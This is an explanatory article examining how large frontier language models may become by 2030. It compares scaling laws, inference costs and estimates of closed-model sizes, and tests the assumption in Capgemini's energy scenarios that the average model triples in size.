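# How large frontier AI models will be by 2030: projections that assume no push for efficiency

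## What model size means and what a no-intervention scenario assumes

In *Exploring the sustainable scaling of AI dilemma*, Desroches, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) at the consulting firm Capgemini Invent assume that the average large language model will triple in size between 2024 and 2030 if nobody acts to make such models leaner. They use this assumption as one input to their projection of how much electricity large companies' use of AI will consume.

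Size here means the number of parameters. A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next, and its parameters are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, call the parameter count the most accurate measure of a model's size and note that it directly affects how many operations the model performs for a request and how much memory it occupies.

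Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about four characters of English. In training, trillions of tokens pass through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its parameters. In inference, which follows training, the model answers requests with its parameters fixed. A provider pays for most of the training once, but pays for inference on every token of every request.

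### Total and active parameters

A dense model, the simplest design, uses every parameter to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides large parts of its network into blocks called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token, leaving the rest idle.

The two counts can differ greatly. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion, or about one eighteenth, are active for any one token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The router chooses only 8 of 256 experts, or one thirty-second (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025), but the active fraction is larger because some parts of the network, including a shared expert, process every token. DeepSeek kept the basic design for its next generation, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

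A claim that a model "tripled in size" can refer to its total parameters or its active parameters, which can grow at different rates. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion total parameters and 21 billion active ones. DeepSeek-V3, released seven months later, had nearly three times as many total parameters but only about three quarters more active ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts training compute per token at 155 billion operations for V2 and 250 billion for V3, a rise of 61%. A projection that triples energy use when size triples assumes, perhaps without saying so, that energy use grows in proportion to whichever parameter count it uses for size.

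### Two rules for compute

The standard rule for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The sum is 6N per token.

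The European Commission (2025) uses the rule in its guidelines for companies that must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act. One example is a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² operations. For a mixture of experts, N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using its total of 671 billion parameters instead would give an answer eighteen times too high.

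Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 74 billion operations per token, or 37 trillion for a 500-token answer. A dense model with the same 671 billion total parameters would need 1.3 trillion operations per token. Since training takes about 6ND operations and inference about 2N per token, inference has used as much compute as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, whatever its size. DeepSeek-V3 reaches that point at about 44 trillion tokens.

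The training rule comes within roughly 10% of the figures Zhao and colleagues report for three models. For Llama 405B, a dense model from Meta, it gives 2,430 billion operations per token, compared with their 2,448 billion. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives 222 billion against 250 billion, and for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba it gives 432 billion against 394 billion. Errors of this size hardly matter when the question is whether models will grow by a factor of three. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

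The rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to all the text before it, which grows with the length of that text and has become harder to ignore. Kaplan and colleagues could omit it because their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula for a standard network, it equals the computation that depends on the parameter count when the text is twelve times as long as the model is wide (width is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token inside the network). DeepSeek-V3 is about 7,000 wide, so the two are equal at around 84,000 tokens. A model working through a large collection of documents can exceed that length, and its size alone then understates the computation needed to run it.

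### Why total parameters still matter

The model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, but the other 634 billion still matter because they have to be in memory. The next token may go to any of the experts, so a provider has to keep all of them loaded.

In the FP16 format, each parameter takes 16 bits, or two bytes. Sharma (2025), in *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference*, calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes and one with a trillion needs about 2 terabytes, while an Nvidia B200 chip holds 192 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 would take up 1.34 terabytes in FP16, which almost fills seven B200s and leaves little room for data about the conversations being served. At 8 bits per parameter, it would fit on four.

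Memory differs from computation, though, because one loaded copy of a model serves many users at once, so a busy provider spends little on memory per user. The memory doesn't have to be the most expensive kind either. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the whole of DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server with a consumer graphics chip, costing around $10,000. That setup suits one user but wouldn't work for a public service.

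Pronk and Zhao measured the energy use of seven small dense models, in which the active and total parameter counts grow together. The models, all from the Pythia family, ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and ran on a desktop computer with two graphics chips. Energy per request fell as they sent more requests at the same time, and levelled off at about 100. At that load, it rose almost in proportion to model size, except that the 410-million-parameter model used about as much energy as the one with a billion parameters. Pronk and Zhao suggest that the smaller model's 24 layers, against 16 in the larger one, leave less work for the chip to do in parallel. The Pythia models share one design, which makes them easier to compare, but the result does not carry over to a mixture of experts a hundred times larger, where the energy per token should be between what the active count and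 the total count imply.

### Scenarios, forecasts and doing nothing

A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, which its author may think unlikely, while a forecast is what its author expects to happen, ideally with probabilities. Desroches and colleagues state explicitly that they offer scenarios. Four of their five cases are "boundary scenarios", meant to mark the extremes of what 2030 could look like, and the fifth lies in between. Two of the four are labelled "do nothing", one with slow adoption of AI and one with fast adoption, and the average model triples in size in both.

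"No intervention" in these two cases leaves out three kinds of restraint:

- Providers do not turn to smaller models. They could do so by training a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, or simply by steering customers to the small models they already sell.
- They do not use quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Models stay at 16 bits until 2030.
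- Nobody limits use on account of the energy it takes.

The no-intervention scenario still assumes other kinds of progress. Chips keep improving at their historical pace of 1.28 times as many operations per watt each year, or 4.4 times as many by 2030, and electricity becomes cleaner under policies already in force. If energy use is proportional to model size, a model three times as large running on chips 4.4 times as efficient would use about a third less energy per token. Total energy use would then grow only if the number of tokens increased.

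The "do nothing" label is also a little misleading about quantization. Providers have reasons to use fewer bits without any intervention, since it saves them memory and money, and DeepSeek already trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers in 2024. Companies following their commercial interests would probably do a good deal of what the scenario counts as restraint. "Do nothing" is therefore best read as an upper bound on waste per token, and business as usual is likely to waste less.

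### From a factor to a yearly rate

A size factor measures growth over a whole period, while most other AI trends are given as yearly rates. A factor of F over n years is equivalent to a yearly growth rate of F^(1/n) − 1. Tripling over the six years from 2024 to 2030 therefore means growing 3^(1/6) − 1, or 20%, a year and doubling about every 3.8 years. If the same tripling started in 2025, the yearly rate would be 25%.

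The research group Epoch AI tracks several related trends. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, covers, among other things, the training compute of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The table compares these rates with the scenario's. For Epoch AI's figures, the six-year factor shows how much each quantity would change if its trend held for six years.

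| Quantity | Per year | Over six years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model size, intermediate scenario | +12% | ×2 | Desroches and colleagues |
| Average model size, "do nothing" | +20% | ×3 | Desroches and colleagues |
| Chip operations per watt, "do nothing" | +28% | ×4.4 | Desroches and colleagues |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | +49% | ×11 | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | ×5 | ×15,600 | Epoch AI |

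Tripling seems a less bold assumption when compared with the last row. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold each year while models grew by 20%, nearly all of the extra compute would go into something other than size, such as more training data.

### Largest, average and most used

"How large will models be?" has at least three answers, and they can move in different directions.

Desroches and colleagues mention a theoretical figure of around 15 trillion parameters for the largest model by 2030. They get it from a projection of how much text will be available and the Chinchilla scaling law, whose recommended ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and compute.

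Model size can also mean the average size of the models on offer, counting each model once regardless of how many people use it. The Capgemini team calculated from a public catalogue of language models that this average doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, a growth rate of 41% a year. A few very large releases can raise this average even if hardly anyone uses them.

Energy use depends on the average size of the models in use, weighted by the tokens each one processes. Hardly anyone outside the providers can measure this, so Desroches and colleagues used a month of downloads of three Llama 3.1 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The version with 8 billion parameters had 4.8 million downloads, the 70 billion version had 406,000, and the 405 billion version had 30,000. Weighted by those downloads, the average model has about 15 billion parameters.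 But downloads miss closed models, which customers reach only through the provider's own service. The team therefore assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had six times as much use as all three Llamas together and put it in the same class as the largest of them. If GPT-4 counts as 405 billion parameters, the average rises to about 350 billion.

For comparison, the plain average of the three Llamas is 161 billion. One assumption about a single closed model changes the usage-weighted figure by a factor of 23, far more than the tripling that the scenario projects for the following six years. The study bases the tripling on the trend in models on offer, then applies it to the models a company uses. This is sound only if customers move to larger models as fast as the models on offer grow.

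## 2019 to 2024: rapid growth, then smaller models

The Capgemini scenario extends a past trend in model size to 2030. In 2021, when sizes were growing much faster, some people made similar projections and expected models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023. The largest model of 2023 probably had fewer than 2 trillion, and the frontier models that followed in 2024 were probably a good deal smaller.

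### Forecasts of 100 trillion parameters

OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia's Megatron-LM (8.3 billion), Google's T5 (11 billion) and Microsoft's Turing-NLG (17.2 billion) followed within about a year. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, had 175 billion. It was 117 times as large as GPT-2 and came fifteen months later, so the largest language model had doubled in size roughly every 2.2 months.

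Jensen Huang (2021), the chief executive of Nvidia, extended this trend in a keynote in April 2021. He said model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and he expected models with several trillion parameters the next year and more than 100 trillion by 2023. His slide showed seven models, from ELMo, with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3. At the pace he quoted, models would have reached 100 trillion parameters in the spring of 2022, so his forecast allowed for some slowing. Nvidia's blog post *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* gives a faster pace, with parameter counts doubling every two months.

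In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told the magazine *Wired* that GPT-4 was several years away and would have about 100 trillion parameters, a figure he said he had gathered from talking to OpenAI. The same month, he announced that 192 of Cerebras's CS-2 computers working together could support models of up to 120 trillion parameters (VentureBeat, 2021). The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a newsletter post on how the rumour spread, names the *Wired* article as the first public source of the 100 trillion figure. The newsletter's writer admits repeating it in September 2021.

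By January 2023, a picture showing a tiny GPT-3 next to an enormous GPT-4 was circulating on Twitter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the numbers "complete bullshit", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March without disclosing its size. Ege Erdil (2024) estimates that it has 1.8 trillion parameters in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI. If that estimate is right, GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3 and one fifty-fifth of the rumoured size.

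Huang and Feldman both sold the hardware that such models would have needed, which is a reason to discount what they said. Still, model sizes had grown that fast up to 2020. Then the growth of dense models slowed sharply. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters in 2021, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Megatron-Turing NLG was only about three times GPT-3's size after two years, which works out to one doubling every fifteen months. Google's PaLM was barely larger in 2022, at 540 billion (AIwire, 2022).

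Some mixture-of-experts models were larger. Hoffmann and colleagues list Google's Switch Transformer at 1.7 trillion total parameters and its GLaM at 1.2 trillion. These models come closer to Huang's forecast for 2022, but they cost far less to train than dense models of the same size. A model with 100 trillion parameters would still be almost 60 times the size of Switch Transformer.

### The Kaplan scaling law

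Developers had a published reason for making models so large. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many small models, none with more than 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted formulas to their loss. Loss is a measure of error that falls as a model gives more probability to the token that comes next. In these fits, each doubling of the parameter count cut the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had enough training data.

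A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data, because training compute is proportional to the two multiplied together. Kaplan and colleagues found that most of any extra compute (C) should go into size (N) and not into data (D):

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that with ten times as much compute, the best model is 5.4 (10^0.73) times as large and trains on only 1.9 (10^0.27) times as many tokens. The paper argued that "big models may be more important than big data" because large models learn more from each token. It therefore recommended training a very large model and stopping well before it has learned all it can.

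Many developers followed this advice. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and so did Gopher, although it was 60% larger.

The paper also included a warning that the 100-trillion-parameter forecasts left out. Its recipe adds data so slowly that, if compute keeps growing, the predicted loss eventually falls below the minimum that the paper's separate formula for data allows. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that this contradiction would appear at around 1 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and that their laws would have to stop holding at or before that point. The top of that range, 10 trillion parameters, is still a tenth of what Huang expected.

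Training compute was also growing too slowly for Huang's forecast. Under the 0.73 exponent, a model of 100 trillion parameters would take about 6,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020, that increase would take more than five years, and Huang had allowed less than three. He had extrapolated from past model sizes. To meet his forecast, developers would have had to either spend far more than they were on course to or train their models on much less data than even Kaplan and colleagues advised.

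### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same question using more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They used three methods. In the first, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which size gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried a range of sizes within each. At a given budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones were trained on too little data.

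The third method was to fit one formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. With a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less data, so the best choice is the point at which the smaller size penalty exactly makes up for the larger data penalty. Solving for that point gives

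N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and size and data should grow at the same rate. The fitted values of α and β were 0.34 and 0.28, so the exponent is a little below one half. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73.

Under the newer law, a model trained with ten times as much compute should therefore be 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as large, compared with 5.4 times under the Kaplan law. With a thousand times as much compute, the model should be 32 times as large under the newer law and 155 times as large under the Kaplan law, so a projection of size from compute depends heavily on which law it uses.

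Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run, and a model does best when the schedule for lowering it matches the run's length. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models, and estimated how shorter runs would do from the loss partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have been with a matching schedule. Because short runs use less compute, it distorted the estimate of how the best model size changes with compute. Many of the earlier models were also very small, often under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw the relationship between compute and the best size bend slightly at larger scales.

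The new results also implied a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the training rule C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best size for a given amount of compute is the square root of C/120. The table applies this formula to the large dense models of the time, using sizes and token counts from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute |
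|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 34 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 70 billion |

By this standard, the first five models were three to six times too large for the compute used to train them. The 2021 forecasts had extended a trend that resulted partly from a mistake about how to train models.

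The last row is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law. It used about the same training compute as Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, worse in four and equally well in two. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% compared with Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four. Forecasters surveyed in 2021 expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

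The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla was trained on more text, so its training data may have included more of the test material, and Hoffmann and colleagues give less weight to some of their language-modelling results for this reason. They also changed the training algorithm and slightly changed how the model splits text into tokens, so size and data were not the only differences, and they had only two training runs at this scale. It is still hard to attribute a gap of seven to eleven points on such varied tasks to these weaknesses, especially as the old law predicted that the smaller model would do worse.

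The exact numbers are less certain than the direction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work from partly reconstructed data, questions the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues report. The interval for the model size exponent under the third method, for example, runs only from 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann and colleagues also thought they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

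The Chinchilla law implied that very large models were a long way off. The Chinchilla paper estimates that a model with 1 trillion parameters is the best choice only with about 221 times Gopher's compute and 21 trillion tokens of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 100-trillion-parameter model in the forecasts would need 2,000 trillion tokens and nearly 4 million times as much compute as GPT-3.

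### Why heavy use favours smaller models

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Altman told an audience at MIT that this was probably "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he wanted to focus on capability and would happily get it from fewer parameters, or from several smaller models working together. The Decoder reports that he compared the race for parameters to the race for clock speed among chipmakers in the 1990s and 2000s. Phone chips today are far more powerful than those processors, and hardly anyone knows their clock speed. Altman acknowledged that parameter counts might keep rising.

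Despite this remark, Altman has not turned against scaling in general. In a later talk at Stanford, he argued that the data clearly support continued scaling, according to The Decoder. Scaling can mean more compute or more data as well as more parameters.

Meyer suggests that cost was behind the remark, since training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million. But by then OpenAI also had a very popular product to run, and the Chinchilla law does not include running costs. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A provider that expects heavy use wants the lowest total cost for a given quality.

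That total follows from the two rules for compute, 6ND for training and 2N per token for inference. If T is the number of tokens a model processes for its users over its lifetime,

total compute = 6ND + 2NT = 2N × (3D + T)

Training and inference compute are both proportional to N. A smaller model needs a larger D to reach the same quality, but a larger D raises only the training compute. When T is small compared with 3D, the extra training uses more compute than the smaller model saves. When T is large, reducing N matters most.

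Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked this out with the fitted formula from Hoffmann and colleagues. In one of their cases, a provider wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, or 4 billion requests of 500 tokens each. It can get the same quality from a model with 7 billion parameters by training it for longer. The training tokens in this table are approximate, worked back from their formula and results.

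| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.32 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 4.8 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Inference compute (2NT) | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Total | 10.0 × 10²² | 8.3 × 10²² |

The smaller model costs about 15% more to train and 46% less to run, and the provider saves 17% overall. It recovers the extra training cost after about 0.6 trillion tokens. If demand turned out to be 10 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the saving would be 37%, and an even smaller model would have been better. (The larger model has about 48 training tokens per parameter here, more than the usual 20, because Sardana and colleagues used the third of the Chinchilla fits, which favours smaller models.)

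The saving depends on how much use a provider expects. For a 7-billion-parameter model that will serve only 0.1 trillion tokens, "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" recommends going down to 6 billion parameters, a change hardly worth making. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, it recommends 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training data, which cuts total compute by 28%. The provider has to guess demand before training starts, and if the model gets little use, the provider will have paid more for training and saved little on running it.

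One hypothesis held that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size could never match a Chinchilla-size model, however long it trained. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters and found no such limit. Their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones were still improving at up to 1,000. However, the models improved more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts. The estimated savings of 17% and 28% come from such a formula, so the real savings are probably smaller, especially for models that are very small for their quality.

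Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and released a version of each with 70 billion parameters. Training compute for that version rose 7.5 times, but its size didn't change. Under the Chinchilla law, the same increase in compute would have made it 2.7 times as large.

### Smaller frontier models in 2023 and 2024

In December 2024 Erdil argued that frontier models had become about ten times smaller. He calculated that if they had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then. He thought the largest actually had around 400 billion.

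His strongest evidence comes from open models, whose sizes are public. The two best at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks, were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, and both scored higher overall than the original GPT-4. Their scores show that a much smaller model could match GPT-4 by 2024, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling one.

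Erdil had to estimate the sizes of closed models from their prices and speeds. Neither company has confirmed the estimates in the table.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 | about 200 billion |

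GPT-4o costs a sixth as much as GPT-4 and runs roughly two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Smaller models are cheaper and faster to run, so GPT-4o is likely to be smaller. To estimate its size, Erdil used a model of inference costs to calculate how fast and how cheaply OpenAI's Nvidia H200 chips could run GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. He assumed that OpenAI in effect rents out the chips at $3 an hour. A version about one eighth the size of GPT-4 best fitted GPT-4o's price and speed, which gives roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil says this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.

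The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Erdil concedes that a provider with very well-optimised software might be able to run the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. His reasons for concluding that Sonnet is smaller than GPT-4 are that Anthropic probably charges well above its costs and that the model hardly slows down on long texts. If Anthropic's margin was thin, Sonnet could have been much larger than 400 billion parameters.

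Another difficulty is which parameters to count. If GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, as leaks at the time suggested, then only part of its 1.8 trillion parameters was active for any token. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Erdil counts among the largest of late 2024, might then have needed as much computation per token as GPT-4 did. Total parameters would still have fallen, but computation per token would have fallen less than tenfold. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared two weeks after Erdil's article, has more total parameters than any of his estimates for current models, but only 37 billion are active for any token.

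Even a fall half as large as Erdil estimated would matter for the Capgemini scenario. The scenario bases its tripling on a catalogue of models whose average size doubled in two years. Over nearly the same period, the most capable models, which also had many of the users, were shrinking. The average could therefore rise while many users moved to smaller models.

### Why models shrank, and why Erdil expected them to grow again

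Erdil gives several reasons why models became smaller. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, demand for AI rose much faster than providers had expected. This made inference a large part of their costs, which is the reason Sardana and colleagues give for training smaller models for longer. Providers also learned to distil large models, for instance by training a small model on high-quality text written by a large one. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled. The move from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law would have made models smaller even without any demand for inference.

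Two newer techniques also favored smaller models. The first lets a model reason at length before it answers. If it writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, it produces eleven times as many tokens, and T in the formula for total compute grows by the same factor. Users also have to wait for the reasoning, so speed matters more. The second technique has models generate their own training data. A developer can use a lot of compute to produce each token of this data, so training compute can rise while model size and the number of training tokens stay the same.

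Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last. Developers could switch from one scaling law to the other only once, and he doubted that demand would jump again as it had after GPT-4. Reasoning and synthetic data could bring further gains, but there were probably limits to what a very small model could do with them. Better chips would also make larger models affordable. He also expected a larger model to make better use of a generous budget for answering a question than a smaller model with the same budget, because a small model may lose track of a long chain of reasoning or miss patterns that a hard problem requires.

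Erdil thought it 80% likely that most models of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He thought it 60% likely that frontier models would then grow by less than a factor of 10 over the following three years.

He expected slow growth mainly because of the price of very large models. He calculated that chips of the time could run a model with 100 trillion parameters, about 50 times the size of GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens per second. But it would have to cost around $3,000 per million output tokens, which he thought was getting close to the cost of hiring a person for the same work. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. He called this speculation and advised against putting much weight on it.

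The 60% forecast allows much faster growth than the Capgemini scenario assumes. Growing by a factor of 10 in three years means 115% a year, while tripling over six years means 20%. If the next generation started at GPT-4's estimated size and grew by just under that factor, the largest models would have nearly 18 trillion parameters in 2028, more than the theoretical 15 trillion that Desroches and colleagues mention for 2030. Erdil gave a 40% chance to growth at least that fast. His forecast is only about the frontier, though, and the sizes of frontier and average models had diverged widely from 2022 to 2024.

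## January 2025: the scenario in which the average model triples in size

Desroches and colleagues submitted their paper on 24 January 2025, about six weeks after Erdil argued that frontier models were shrinking. They wanted to give large companies a way to estimate the environmental impact of their AI. Providers disclose little, and 64% of companies told Capgemini's research institute that AI's energy use was too complex to measure.

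All six authors work for Capgemini Invent and declare that they are employees, shareholders or option holders of Capgemini. The firm has a business interest in the subject. According to Sustainable Brands, it has developed a framework for making companies' AI more sustainable, with diagnostics, staff training and governance models. Clients who expect a steep rise in energy use have more reason to want such help. But the paper's supplement gives nearly all the inputs, so anyone can redo most of the calculation.

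### A fictive company with 100 uses of AI

The team modelled a very large fictive company with 100 uses of AI, such as a sales forecast or an internal chatbot. Of these, 71 are traditional AI, meaning models that each do one narrow task, and 29 are generative. The team took the mix of generative uses from a list of more than 350 AI projects that Capgemini had developed for clients:

- 28% are chatbots.
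- 39% look up documents and pass them to the model along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.
- 33% are agents, which call other software and work in several steps.

The team found very few reports on how many people use each application, so it relied partly on Capgemini's own experience. Its figures average 2,341 users per generative application and 73 per traditional one. Each request to a language model also takes far more energy than one to a traditional model. Generative AI therefore accounts for 99.9% of the company's AI electricity use, and the traditional applications hardly affect the results.

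Generative models come in three size classes, each with one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models as its reference.

| Class | Reference model | Chip slices | Output tokens per second | Energy per chat request | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5–15 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 127 | 0.093 Wh | 13.1% |
| Medium (40–150 billion) | Llama 3.1 70B | 19 | 43 | 1.55 Wh | 1.1% |
| High (over 200 billion, or able to handle images) | Llama 3.1 405B | 106 | 22 | 17.3 Wh | 85.8% |

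The team calculated the energy per request from how much hardware a model occupies and for how long. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and the team added 30% for other data in memory. The total fills 106 slices of Nvidia A100 chips, each with 10 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of about 50 watts. An average chat answer has 208 tokens, which Llama 405B takes about 10 seconds to write at the speed cloud providers offered in 2024, including the wait for the first token. In that time the slices use 14.9 watt-hours. Adding 15% for cooling and other data centre overheads gives 17.2 watt-hours, almost exactly the published figure.

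An agent's request to the same model takes 95.8 watt-hours, because the agent calls the model about three times and gets 391 tokens back each time. The fictional company uses 3.9 gigawatt-hours a year. If all 2,000 companies on the Forbes Global 2000 used AI the same way, they would need 7.8 terawatt-hours a year.

These figures leave out the energy used for the original training of the language models, because the team saw no fair way to divide it between companies and the general public. Model size therefore affects the results only through inference, although training a larger model also takes more energy.

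### Five scenarios for 2030

Desroches and colleagues project the company's energy use to 2030 by multiplying it by a factor for each thing that changes. The last column of the table gives the result as an index, with 2024 as 100.

| Scenario | Chat and retrieval use | Agent use | Model size | Output tokens | Precision | Hardware efficiency | Energy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ascent ("do nothing") | ×5.3 | ×6.1 | ×3 | ×1.33 | 16-bit | ×4.4 | 552 |
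| High adoption without boundaries ("do nothing") | ×10.1 | ×13.9 | ×3 | ×3 | 16-bit | ×4.4 | 2,440 |
| Limited growth with efficiency breakthrough | ×5.3 | ×6.1 | ×1 | ×1.33 | 20% of use at 8-bit | ×4.4 × 4.8 | 30 |
| Technological breakthrough | ×10.1 | ×13.9 | ×3 | ×3 | 20% of use at 8-bit | ×4.4 × 4.8 | 402 |
| Intermediate | ×7.4 | ×9.3 | ×2 | ×2 | 16-bit | ×4.4 | 755 |

The growth rates for AI use come from market forecasts. At the low end, the use of agents grows by 35% a year and that of other generative AI by 32%. At the high end, the rates are 55% and 47%.

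The factors for output tokens reflect the spread of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The team assumed that these models produce about five times as many tokens as ordinary ones and would account for a tenth of use. Those assumptions should give a factor of 1.4, slightly more than the 1.33 in the supplement. In the high-adoption case, more complex chatbots and teams of agents triple the output. For the limited-growth scenario, the supplement gives 1.13 in one place and 1.33 in another, and the published index is consistent with 1.33.

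In the "do nothing" cases, providers focus on performance and keep building larger models in what the team calls "the race to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Only the limited-growth scenario keeps the average size constant. It assumes that companies become more frugal and that small language models spread widely.

The technological-breakthrough scenario is classed as efficient, but models triple in size in it too. The team reasoned that AI could spread as fast as the scenario assumes only if providers did not limit the size and complexity of their models. Almost all of the efficiency in this scenario comes from better chips.

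### Where the factor of three comes from

The supplement's one paragraph on the factor starts from the doubling in average model size between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, which the team calculated from the *Models Table*, a catalogue on LifeArchitect.ai. If the average kept doubling every two years, it would double three times by 2030 and reach 8 times its 2024 level.

The team then considered how training text limits model size. Their theoretical maximum of about 15 trillion parameters implies 300 trillion tokens of text at the Chinchilla ratio. They cite a report by LangChain (2024), a company that makes tools for building AI applications, as the source for the amount of text. That report covers which products developers use and has no projection of training data. The citation is probably a mistake, since the reference list also includes a paper by Villalobos and colleagues on whether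 AI developers will run out of human-written text.

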